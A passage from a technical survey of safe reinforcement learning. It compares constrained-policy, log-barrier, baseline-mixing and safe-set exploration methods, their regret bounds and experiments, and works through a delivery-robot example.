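The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next update. Chow and colleagues prove that a feasible policy always leads to another feasible policy with at least as much reward, but they do not prove that the sequence reaches the best safe policy. The allowances are certain to include an optimal policy only if the baseline is already close to one, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to check.

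They assume a feasible baseline "without loss of generality" and suggest the policy with the lowest cost as an example. That policy is easy to compute if the model is known, but an agent that does not know the costs would have to learn the policy first.

The experiments used a grid of 625 squares with obstacles. The planning tests used a known model and an initial policy that minimised cost. In these tests, safe policy iteration performed well and stayed feasible at every obstacle density, while Lagrangian methods began to violate the cost limit as obstacles became denser. In the learning tests, Chow and colleagues made the task harder by starting from a randomised policy. They report that once their algorithms found a safe policy, all later ones were safe. But the theorem does not cover the period before the first safe policy. According to *ProSh*, the guarantees of such methods also depend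 on accurate learned cost estimates and a well-behaved baseline.

### Log barriers

Interior-point methods keep a policy away from the limit by making the last bit of room below it very expensive. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought this idea to constrained reinforcement learning. With one constraint, their algorithm maximises

R(π) + (1/t) log(τ − C(π)),

although in practice it replaces R with PPO's objective. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches τ. The setting t controls the strength of this barrier, and a larger t makes it matter only very close to the limit.

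For the robot with t = 20, the best policy drives fast on 43% of days. It has an expected cost of 0.136 and earns 0.50, which is 0.05 less than the fair coin. With t = 50, the best policy drives fast on 47% of days and earns 0.02 less than the fair coin. Both differences equal 1/t, the largest loss that the theorem in the IPO paper allows for one constraint.

The barrier works like a Lagrange multiplier of 1/(t × remaining room), so the multiplier rises before the policy reaches the limit. At the robot's best policy, it is 3.5 for either value of t. The Lagrangian robot had to break the limit for 350 days before its multiplier reached 3.5.

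When the cost exceeds the limit, the objective is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. If the algorithm used the gradient formula there anyway, the gradient's sign would flip and the update would push the cost higher. A log-barrier method therefore needs a strictly feasible start and steps short enough not to cross the limit. As *CSPO* (2026) notes, a larger t reduces the loss of reward but makes the gradients near the limit steeper, so overshooting becomes a greater concern.

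In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that a log-barrier method can keep its policies feasible throughout learning with high probability. The learner estimates cost, reward and their gradients from sampled episodes, and the step size has to be small enough to allow for errors in these estimates. The paper's definition of safe exploration includes the initial policy, so learning has to start from a feasible one.

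With this guarantee, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to get within ε of the optimal reward, apart from a further error due to the limits of the policy class. A comparable primal-dual method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ but guarantees only that the average violation is zero. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for the primal-dual method.

### Safe gradient flow

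Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a different way to limit the step. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, is designed so that an operator can stop training at any time and be left with a safe policy. Let θ be the policy's parameters, and g(θ) = C(π) − τ its excess cost, which is negative for a policy below the limit. Each update picks the new parameters y that promise the largest improvement in reward, less a penalty on long steps, subject to

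αh g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖² / (2h) ≤ 0.

The middle term is the same linear estimate of the change in cost as in CPO, and the squared term makes up for the error in that estimate. If h is small enough for the curvature of the cost, the true excess after the update is at most (1 − αh) g(θ). With αh = 0.5, for example, an update can use up at most half of the remaining room, so updating a safe policy always gives another safe policy.

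This holds for exact values of cost and gradient, but the learner has to estimate them. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes each update needs for the next policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number grows steeply near the cost limit, and for very short steps, halving the gap between the cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of episodes. The probability applies to a single update, so keeping the total risk over 1,500 updates at 1% requires a much smaller δ. This raises the number of episodes per update by a factor of less than 2.5, because that number depends on δ only through its logarithm.

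The tests involved a simulated robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. In the first version, the robot could move in any direction, and Mestres and colleagues built a safe initial policy by hand that steered it away from each obstacle. In the second, the robot had to turn like a wheeled vehicle. They found it difficult to construct a safe policy for it other than standing still, so they started from random parameters, which usually gave an unsafe policy. The share of policies during training with an estimated cost within the limit was:

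| Algorithm | Free movement, safe start | Wheeled robot, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

The gap between CPO and RL-SGF is tiny compared with the large gap between the primal-dual method and both of them. Over 1,500 updates, 99.96% corresponds to fewer than one unsafe policy per run and 99.88% to about two. Each method was run only five times. RL-SGF's advantage in reward was clearer, especially for the wheeled robot.

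For the free-movement version, the runs in the table used 100 episodes per update, or 150,000 in total. With 400 episodes per update, RL-SGF had no violations in that version. Even with 10, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe, so the theoretical requirement may be too cautious for this task. But the safe start relied on knowing where the obstacles were, which is a lot for an operator to know in advance. The wheeled robot shows that a useful safe policy can be hard to find even in a simple simulation.

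### Starting from an unsafe policy

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the need for a safe start. Its algorithm, FCPO, replaces the constraint in each update with a penalty of σ times the excess cost. The update then has a solution whatever policy it starts from, and a large enough σ leaves the best safe policy unchanged.

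With exact calculations and a large enough σ, the violation provably never increases from one update to the next, so a policy that satisfies the constraint continues to satisfy it. The algorithm can therefore start from an unsafe policy, but safety throughout learning is guaranteed only if the starting policy is safe. If the robot starts by driving fast every day and each update can change the probability of driving fast by at most 0.1, the penalty leads it through the same five unsafe policies as the fallback rule. The result also doesn't guarantee that the violation ever reaches zero.

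The practical version of FCPO also uses a trust region, and its worst-case bound contains the same extra term as CPO's, which is again 140 with the numbers used above. The bound also includes any estimated excess that remains after the update.

Sun and colleagues trained each algorithm on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and tested the resulting policies with ten random seeds. The average costs were:

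| Task | CPO | FCPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 64.7 | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.0 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | 5.9 |

FCPO met the cost limit in six of the eight tasks and CPO in four. FCPO also earned the highest reward of the five algorithms in all eight, but it exceeded the limit in the two Goal tasks. The CarCircle comparison is doubtful because the published results for CPO and another algorithm, P3O, are identical there, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. Costs also varied a lot between test runs, with a standard deviation of 23 for FCPO in PointCircle. Because these tests used finished policies, they do not measure how many unsafe policies FCPO ran during training.

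A safe start with a margin can also be impossible. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) studies tasks where the only acceptable cost is zero. If costs cannot be negative, no policy is strictly below that limit, so d and ρ are both zero and a log barrier is not defined for any policy. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region and, subject to that, tries to raise reward. In finite problems, an idealised version converges to the best policy with zero cost, but the policies it runs before then can still be unsafe.

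## Exploring from a known safe policy with cautious cost estimates

Trust-region and barrier methods move from one safe policy to another nearby, and with neural networks their guarantees are mostly approximate. Stronger guarantees are possible when the problem is small enough for the learner to count its visits to every state and action. Several algorithms then provably satisfy the constraint in every episode, with high probability, while their regret grows only as √T. They use pessimistic cost estimates, raised to allow for uncertainty so that the true cost is probably no higher. They also need a baseline policy whose cost is below the limit by a positive margin d, which is given to the algorithm as input.

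### Why the learner needs prior knowledge

Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and each episode is a single decision. One action has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 1, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The threshold is τ = 0.4.

The first policy takes A with some probability p. Its expected cost is p if A is the costly action and 1 − p if B is. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Any first policy therefore breaks the limit in at least one of the two possible worlds.

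Choosing p at random does not help. Every value of p is unsafe in at least one world, so the probabilities of a violation in the two worlds add up to at least 100%, and one of them must be at least 50%. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation with 99% probability in both worlds.

Slater's condition holds in both worlds because one action has zero cost, so ρ is 0.4. The learner would also know everything after a single episode. It fails only because it must choose its first policy before seeing any costs.

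With a threshold of 0.6, the problem disappears, because choosing the action with a fair coin has an expected cost of 0.5 in either world. This policy is therefore a baseline with d = 0.1. The learner needs one policy that is safe in every world it considers possible, but it doesn't have to know the costs.

That policy's expected cost must also be strictly below the threshold τ. If it equals τ, giving any probability to an action that might cost 1 could push the expected cost over the threshold. The learner would have to repeat the baseline forever and would learn nothing about the actions the baseline never takes.

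### OptPess-LP

Liu and colleagues designed OptPess-LP for learners that start with a known safe policy. The name stands for optimism about reward, pessimism about cost, and linear programming. An earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, also avoided violations, but it had to know the transition probabilities in advance, and its regret grew as T^(3/4).

Write c₀ for the baseline's known cost, so that d = τ − c₀, and |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions. Before each episode, OptPess-LP takes four steps:

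- It estimates the mean reward, mean cost and transition probabilities of each action from past episodes. After N observations of an action in a given state and step, the uncertainty is β = √(Z/N), where Z is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem, the number of episodes and δ.
- It raises each estimated cost by (1 + H|S|)β. One β covers the error in the cost itself. The other H|S|β covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the |S| probabilities may be off by β and reaching a different state can add at most H to the cost.
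- It raises each estimated reward by αβ, so that rarely tried actions look attractive. The factor α is a constant that depends on d.
- It calculates the baseline's pessimistic cost. If this is at least (τ + c₀)/2, halfway between the known cost and the threshold, the learner runs the baseline. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most τ.

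With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are accurate to within their uncertainty throughout the run. Every policy's pessimistic cost is then at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test is safe, and the baseline is safe by assumption.

The halfway rule is needed even though the baseline is known to be safe, because the linear program uses only the table of pessimistic costs. At first these costs are so high that even the baseline fails the test. Running the baseline lowers them. Once the baseline passes by some margin, policies close to it pass too, and the learner can start trying other actions.

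This can take a long time. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline is driving slowly, with c₀ = 0.05 and d = 0.10, and the run lasts 10,000 days with δ = 0.01. Z is then about 17.7. The robot has only one state, so it needs no margin for transition errors. If its estimate of the cost of driving slowly is accurate, the pessimistic cost falls below the halfway point of 0.10 once β is below 0.05. This takes about 7,100 days, so the robot drives slowly for more than 19 years before it tries anything else.

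Even then, the linear program can use untested actions on only about 1.2% of days, because the formula pessimistically estimates their cost at 4.2, although no cost can exceed 1. Capping the estimate at 1 would raise that share to 5.6%.

### Why a small margin raises regret

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of OptPess-LP is at most

H³ √(|S|³|A|T) / d + H⁵|S|³|A| / min(d, d²).

The part that grows with √T is H/d times as large as the bound that Efroni and colleagues proved for their linear programs, which allow positive violation to grow as √T. The extra factor comes from requiring zero violation.

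The other part comes mainly from the initial phase with the baseline. To pass the test, the learner has to measure the baseline's cost to within about d/2. The uncertainty in this measurement shrinks as 1/√N after N episodes, so the phase takes on the order of 1/d² episodes when d is small.

The 1/d in the √T part has a different cause. The optimal policy π* often has a pessimistic cost above the threshold, so the linear program cannot select it. But it can select a mixture of π* and the baseline. Let x be the amount by which the pessimistic cost of π* exceeds its true cost. The true cost is at most τ, so the pessimistic cost is at most τ + x. The baseline has passed the test, so its own pessimistic cost is below τ − d/2. A mixture that gives π* a share γ therefore passes if

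γx ≤ (1 − γ)d/2, which means γ ≤ d / (d + 2x).

When x = 0.10, the learner can give π* a share of one third if d = 0.10, but less than 5% if d = 0.01.

A mixture with a small share of π* may earn little reward. The bonus for uncertain actions must therefore be large enough that the optimistic reward of the policy the learner selects is at least the true reward of π*. Since the reward of π* is at most H, a total bonus of 2Hx/d is enough. The excess x is at most 2(1 + H|S|) times the total uncertainty β over the episode, which is why Liu and colleagues include the term 4H(1 + H|S|)/d in α.

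Regret is then at most the total amount by which the learner overestimates the reward of its own policies. A larger bonus means larger overestimates, so halving d doubles the bound. The overestimates shrink over time because running a policy provides data on the actions it takes. Actions that no promising policy takes can remain uncertain without harming the result.

The proof also works if the operator knows only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, which then takes the place of c₀.

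### DOPE and DOPE+

Liu and colleagues did not test OptPess-LP experimentally. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented it in *DOPE* and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches, while its regret grew almost linearly with the number of episodes. The calculation for the robot explains this result, because a √T bound describes long-run growth, which may start only after more episodes than most applications will ever have.

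Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic costs and the reward bonus but adds a second kind of optimism. OptPess-LP evaluates policies with the estimated transition probabilities, while DOPE uses whichever transition probabilities give the best result among those that are plausible given the data. For example, if a shortcut might lead quickly to a customer, DOPE plans as if it does until the data rule this out. This makes the learner more likely to leave the baseline, while the pessimistic costs keep it within the limit.

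DOPE also uses a finer measure of uncertainty for transitions. If an action nearly always leads to the same next state, its margin shrinks roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N. The √T part of the regret bound becomes

H³|S| √(|A|T) / d,

which is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √|S|, or 10 for a problem with 100 states. Bura and colleagues report that DOPE clearly outperformed the earlier algorithms in their simulations, one of which was AlwaysSafe. AlwaysSafe also avoids violations, but it has no regret guarantee and works only for problems with a special structure.

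DOPE+, the algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), uses less conservative cost estimates and reduces the dependence on episode length. According to Zuo and Stradi, its regret is at most of the order of

H^2.5 |S| √(|A|T) / d + H⁵|S|³|A| / d².

For 100-step episodes, replacing H³ with H^2.5 makes the √T term ten times smaller. But the factor 1/d remains for both DOPE and DOPE+. The proof for DOPE+ again mixes the optimal policy with the baseline and needs a bonus proportional to H/d to make up for the lost reward.

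### Mixing a new policy with the baseline

In OptPess-LP, the mixture of π* and the baseline appears mainly in the proof. S-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues proposed for problems where rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, carries out the mixing directly. It selects a new policy using optimistic costs, meaning the estimated costs minus their uncertainty. That policy may well be unsafe. S-OPS then calculates its pessimistic cost w, which it caps at H. If w is at most τ, it runs the new policy. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin before the episode:

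- It runs the baseline with probability λ = (w − τ) / (w − c₀).
- It runs the new policy with probability 1 − λ = d / (w − c₀).

If the true cost of the new policy is w, the expected cost is λc₀ + (1 − λ)w, which equals τ. If the true cost is lower, the expected cost is below τ. With several cost limits, S-OPS uses the largest λ that any of them requires.

Suppose the robot's new policy is to drive fast every day, and its baseline is still to drive slowly:

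| Pessimistic cost w of driving fast | Probability of driving fast | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

On the first day the robot has no data on driving fast, so w is 1, the highest possible cost. It can still drive fast with a probability of 0.11, so it doesn't need an initial phase with only the baseline. As it collects data, w falls towards the true cost of 0.25 and the robot drives fast more often, reaching the optimal probability of 0.5 when w = 0.25. Until then, it leaves part of its cost allowance unused because it has to plan for the worst case.

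Progress is slow at first. In a 10,000-day run with δ = 0.01, the robot needs more than 100 fast days before its pessimistic estimate falls below 1. If each day is fast with probability 0.11, that takes about 1,000 days.

The coin toss decides the policy for the whole episode. For example, suppose a robot makes ten decisions a day, with τ = 1.5 and a baseline cost of 0.5. An untested policy could have a cost of up to 10, so S-OPS runs it with a probability of 1.0/9.5, or about 0.11. The robot therefore follows a possibly unsafe policy on about one day in ten, and its expected cost on that day could be nearly seven times the limit.

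This still counts as zero violation because C(πₜ) also averages over the coin toss, although anyone who knew the result of the toss would know that the robot might be unsafe today. OptPess-LP relies on averages too, since its policies can choose actions at random, but S-OPS can concentrate all the risk in a few whole episodes.

With one coin toss per episode, the expected cost is a weighted average of the two policies' costs, whatever the transition probabilities are. Tossing again before each decision would spread the risk more evenly, but the expected cost would then depend on how the two policies interact, and so on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. The single-toss calculation still depends on c₀ being accurate, so it no longer guarantees safety if the baseline's cost has risen since the operator measured it.

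Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √T/min(d, d²) for S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/d for the same algorithm by refining the proof. The learner loses reward when it runs the baseline, which happens with probability λ. The mixing rule can be rewritten as

λ = (1 − λ)(w − τ) / d.

The term (1 − λ)(w − τ) is the new policy's estimated excess cost times the probability of running that policy. The excess therefore counts only to the extent that the learner also collects data that will reduce it. The original proof counted the excess in full, even in episodes when the learner almost certainly ran the baseline, which added another factor of 1/d.

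### Finding a better baseline safely

Even with the improved bound, a poor baseline limits exploration for the entire run. Suppose the operator has tested slow driving only enough to establish that its cost is at most 0.14. The input margin is then 0.01, and S-OPS can run an untested policy on only 1.2% of days (0.01/0.86). But a parked robot has a margin of 0.15. If the robot could discover this without breaking the limit, it could use parking as its baseline and explore much faster.

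Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, starts with a search for such a policy and ignores reward while it searches. It repeats the following steps:

- It uses optimistic costs and transition probabilities to calculate the largest margin that any policy could plausibly have, and selects the policy that would achieve it. Call this margin M. With high probability, M is at least ρ.
- It calculates the selected policy's pessimistic cost w. With high probability, the policy's true margin is at least τ − w.
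- It stops and keeps the original baseline if d is at least M/2. It stops and switches to the selected policy if τ − w is at least M/2.
- Otherwise it mixes the selected policy with the original baseline using the S-OPS rule. After the selected policy has run once, MA-OPS updates its estimates and starts again.

When the search ends, the learner has a baseline with a known margin of at least ρ/2. It runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes. The estimate M has to be optimistic, because an estimate below ρ could end the search before the learner has found a policy with a large enough margin.

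The robot's search ends with a baseline whose cost is at most 0.075. S-OPS can then run an untested policy on 8% of days instead of 1.2%. During the search, the robot doesn't know which action has the lowest cost, so it may occasionally have to drive fast until the data show that another action costs less. The mixing rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode of the search. CV-OPS, an earlier algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, looks for a baseline without starting from one, but it can violate the constraint while it searches.

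The length of the search depends on both margins. The gap is the difference between M and τ − w. The learner stops once the gap is at most ρ/2, so the gap is larger than ρ/2 on every run before that. The gaps shrink as the learner collects data, and their sum over n runs of selected policies is at most of order √n. So nρ/2 is at most of order √n, and n is at most of order 1/ρ².

The learner must also run the original baseline between these tests. By the mixing rule, the expected number of baseline episodes before each test is at most the gap divided by d. The gaps add up to order 1/ρ, so the search uses the baseline for about 1/(dρ) episodes. Since d is at most ρ, the whole search also takes order 1/(dρ) episodes.

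The regret of MA-OPS is therefore of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). The table compares the bounds for d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem:

| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Value | Can rewards change between episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √T/d + 1/min(d, d²) | 110,000 | No |
| DOPE+ | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 | No |
| S-OPS, original proof | √T/min(d, d²) | 10,000,000 | Yes |
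| S-OPS, improved proof | √T/d | 100,000 | Yes |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 11,000 | Yes |

In a one-step problem, regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, or 1,000,000 in total, so the original S-OPS bound is uninformative here. The improved bound becomes informative after 10,000 episodes and the MA-OPS bound after about 1,400. In multi-armed bandits, the SOLB algorithm had already achieved √T/ρ, but its main analysis assumed that the learner starts with the policy that has the largest margin. MA-OPS achieves the same rate without needing to know that policy, but its bound has an additional 1/(dρ) term.

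The comparison shows how the bounds depend on the margins, but it doesn't predict what a real robot would lose. The full bound for MA-OPS is of order

H²|X| √(|A|T) / ρ + H²|X|³|A| / (dρ),

where |X| counts a state again for each step at which it can occur. For 10 steps, |X| = 100, four actions and the same margins, the second term is 400 billion. The largest possible regret in a million such episodes is only 10 million. The bound on the length of the search is 4 billion episodes. Actual searches may be far shorter, but Zuo and Stradi report no experiments, so it is unclear whether MA-OPS would beat DOPE or even S-OPS in practice.

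### Why no safe algorithm can do better

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every episode can improve on √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), apart from constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. They compare pairs of worlds, as in the example with actions A and B, but now the learner has a baseline. In each episode, the learner makes one decision among three actions. The cost threshold is 0.5, and the baseline's cost is 0.5 − d.

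The √T/ρ term comes from an example in which one action earns 0.5 more than the other two. In one world, its expected cost is exactly 0.5, so it is safe and optimal. In the other, its expected cost is higher by 1/(8√T), so the learner has to mix it with a more cautious action. The most cautious action has a margin of ρ, so the learner must choose the cautious actions with probability at least about 1/(8ρ√T) in every episode.

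The costs differ so little that the learner cannot reliably tell the two worlds apart in T episodes. It therefore has to be just as cautious in the world where the best action is safe, and loses reward for no benefit. With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, the costs differ by 0.000125, and the learner has to take a cautious action about once every 800 episodes. The proof gives a minimum regret of √T/(32ρ), or about 310.

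Stradi and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order √T/ρ with a similar pair of worlds. Their result applies to any algorithm whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T, so allowing a small amount of violation doesn't remove this term.

For the 1/(dρ) term, the baseline earns nothing and each of the other two actions earns 1. One of them costs 0.5 − ρ and the other 0.5 + 2ρ, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Until it finds out, it needs policies that are safe in both worlds. The best it can do is to divide some probability p evenly between the two actions. Their average cost is 0.5 + ρ/2, so the policy is safe only if

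pρ/2 ≤ (1 − p)d, which means p ≤ 2d / (ρ + 2d).

With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the learner can try the unknown actions in at most one episode in six. It needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations to tell their costs apart, and it gets on the order of d/ρ observations per episode. Learning which action is safe therefore takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, and the learner receives no reward in most of them. If d = ρ, 1/(dρ) becomes 1/d², which matches an earlier lower bound for multi-armed bandits.

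The rewards are the same in every episode in both pairs of worlds, so the lower bound also applies when rewards never change. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in T, 1/d and 1/ρ, but their values are far apart. The lower-bound proof for the 1/(dρ) term guarantees a regret of only 1/(1152dρ), which is less than 1 for these margins.

The two terms also show how much an operator gains by testing the baseline more before deployment. If more tests raise d from 0.01 to 0.05 while ρ stays at 0.1, the S-OPS bound for a million episodes falls from 100,000 to 20,000. The MA-OPS bound falls only from 11,000 to 10,200, because MA-OPS would have found a better baseline anyway. For 10,000 episodes, the MA-OPS bound falls from 2,000 to 1,200, so the extra tests matter more when the learner has fewer episodes to make up for a slow start.

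## Keeping every state safe with safe sets, shields and backup controllers

The methods so far limit an expected cost, which suits harms that an operator can repair. Suppose the delivery robot works near an open stairwell and the cost is 1 if it falls in. A threshold of τ = 0.15 would allow a fall on 15% of days, so the robot would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a month. Even with τ = 0.001, the chance of at least one fall in 1,000 days is 63%, and the first fall may end the learning.

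*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) links this problem to ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Standard exploration algorithms rely on this assumption because they send the agent to states it has rarely visited. Most physical systems are not ergodic and would break before the agent had explored much. The paper therefore defines safety as the ability to return.

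Other methods set a limit for every state the agent enters. The agent has to judge a state before visiting it, because entering an unsafe state is a failure. It needs a safe starting state and a way to infer whether states it has not visited are safe. It can assume that neighbouring states are similarly safe, or use a model of the dynamics, meaning how the system responds to each action.

### Growing a safe set from a seed

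SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, handles problems without movement, such as tuning a drone's controller. It can test any setting at any time, provided it has certified that setting as safe. A robot on a pavement cannot jump between positions in this way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the idea to agents that have to travel. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads, but not how safe each state is. Every state has a safety value that must be at least h, and the aim is to map the safe region, not to earn reward. SafeMDP works with four elements:

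- A safe seed, which is a set of states known to be safe, with safe paths between them. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there.
- A smoothness assumption, which says that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- A confidence bound. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function together with its uncertainty, turns noisy measurements into a lower bound l(s) on each state's safety value.
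- An expansion rule. A new state s joins the safe set if some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h. The agent must also be able to reach s in one step from the set and return through certified states.

For example, take a pavement of eight squares in a row. The robot tips into the road on any square narrower than 1.0 m, and it can measure a square's width only while standing on it. The operator knows that the widths of neighbouring squares differ by at most 0.3 m, so L = 0.3.

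| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True width (m) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Lower bound once measured (m) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | – | – | – |

The robot starts on square 1, the seed, and measures its width, getting a lower bound of 1.4 m. Square 2 must therefore be at least 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 m wide, so the robot can enter it and come back. Squares 3 and 4 qualify in the same way, and square 5 only just qualifies (1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 m). The lower bound of 1.1 m on square 5 guarantees only 0.8 m for square 6, so the robot goes no further.

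Without a seed, the safe set stays empty, because a square can join only on the basis of another square already in it. The robot can't collect data first either, because it would have to stand on a square that might be unsafe.

Squares 7 and 8 are safe, but the robot never reaches them because the only route crosses square 6. Telling the robot that square 8 is safe wouldn't help, because it would still have no safe path there. If all the customers live beyond square 6, the robot can explore perfectly and still make no deliveries. Turchetta and colleagues therefore measure success against the largest region that any algorithm could safely reach from the same seed.

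The outcome also depends on L. If the operator cautiously set L = 0.6, square 1 would guarantee only 0.8 m for square 2, and the robot would never leave its seed. If the operator wrongly set L = 0.1, the robot would count square 6 as safe after measuring square 2, because 1.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.1, and would eventually drive into the gap.

The return condition matters where the robot can't go back the way it came. Suppose a ramp too steep to climb leads from square 3 down to a wide courtyard. The courtyard passes the width test, but the robot isn't allowed to enter it without a certified way out.

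SafeMDP identifies states where a favorable measurement could certify more states as safe, picks the most uncertain of them, and travels there by the shortest safe path. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. Because δ bounds the chance of entering even one unsafe state during the entire run, this guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost.

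The theorem needs very wide confidence intervals. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ).

B limits how irregular the safety function can be, and γ is the most information that t measurements can provide. With δ = 0.01, t = 100 and γ = 1, the intervals extend about 480 standard deviations each way. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiment, so their intervals extended 1.4 standard deviations each way.

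The experiment simulated a rover on a map of a real 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the safety threshold was a cautious 25°. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and a version without the safety condition crossed the edge of a crater. The results are encouraging but come from one map, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the smoothness settings to get both safety and good exploration, which an operator could not do by trial and error on Mars.

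SafeMDP starts from the seed instead of a baseline policy. It requires the safety values and the effects of actions to stay constant. By design, it never revokes a state's certification, so it would still treat square 3 as safe if roadworks narrowed it.

### Staying where a controller can recover

Whether a position is safe for a robot that balances on two wheels depends on its policy. A lean of 5° is harmless if the policy can recover from it, but otherwise the robot falls over. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, therefore certify a policy together with the states from which it can recover. Their learner starts with an approximate model of the dynamics and a policy that returns the system to its resting point from a small region around it.

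The learner also needs a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. The system's energy is often a good choice. Suppose the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c. The system then never leaves this region and eventually comes to rest. The learner expands the region by repeating these steps:

- A Gaussian process predicts the effect of action a in state x and gives an upper bound u(x, a) on the value of v afterwards.
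- The learner checks on a grid of states that its policy lowers v, with enough margin to cover the gaps between grid points. The largest c that passes the check defines the current region.
- It tests the most uncertain action within the region for which u(x, a) ≤ c, so the system lands back inside. The current policy then takes over as a backup.
- It updates the model and the policy, then calculates the region again.

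For example, suppose the current policy can recover from any lean of up to 5°. At a lean of 3°, the robot may test a harder push if the worst plausible result is 4.5°, but not if it is 6°. A bad policy update does no harm, because the learner can return to the previous policy before it collects more data.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright with limited torque. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 data points, the estimated region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning. Like the SafeMDP experiment, this one used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires.

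The method again starts from a baseline policy, but that policy only has to work near the resting point. The dynamics have to stay constant, since a heavy parcel could shrink the region from which the robot can recover. The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 points, but a car with seven needs 100 trillion.

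### Checking a policy in many possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid, but they return to a limit on expected total cost per episode. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. It accepts a policy only if

Cₘ(π) ≤ τ − Δ for every m = 1, …, M,

where Cₘ(π) is the policy's expected cost under version m. If a policy exceeds the tightened limit in even one version, the learner rejects it. With enough versions, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The tightening Δ covers the remaining difference.

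SBSRL also requires each policy to visit sufficiently uncertain states. If the policy with the best predicted reward already does so, the learner doesn't have to explore any further. It stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement. The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The noise in the dynamics is Gaussian, and the true dynamics differ from the initial model by a function whose irregularity has a known bound B.
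- At least one policy stays below τ by a positive margin under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start.
- The initial model and the Gaussian process are smooth enough for the learner to finish in finite time.

The second condition amounts to requiring a baseline policy, and its margin corresponds to the input margin d. The tightening Δ has to be smaller than this margin. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs then satisfies the original limit. The final policy is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe policies. A better policy may remain out of reach if it lies across an unsafe gap, like squares 7 and 8.

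These conditions are demanding in practice. With n state variables, noise of standard deviation σ and costs between 0 and 1,

Δ = ζ √n H² / σ.

For n = 4, H = 100, σ = 0.1 and a margin of 1, one version has to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005. The number of versions must be at least

log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + b))),

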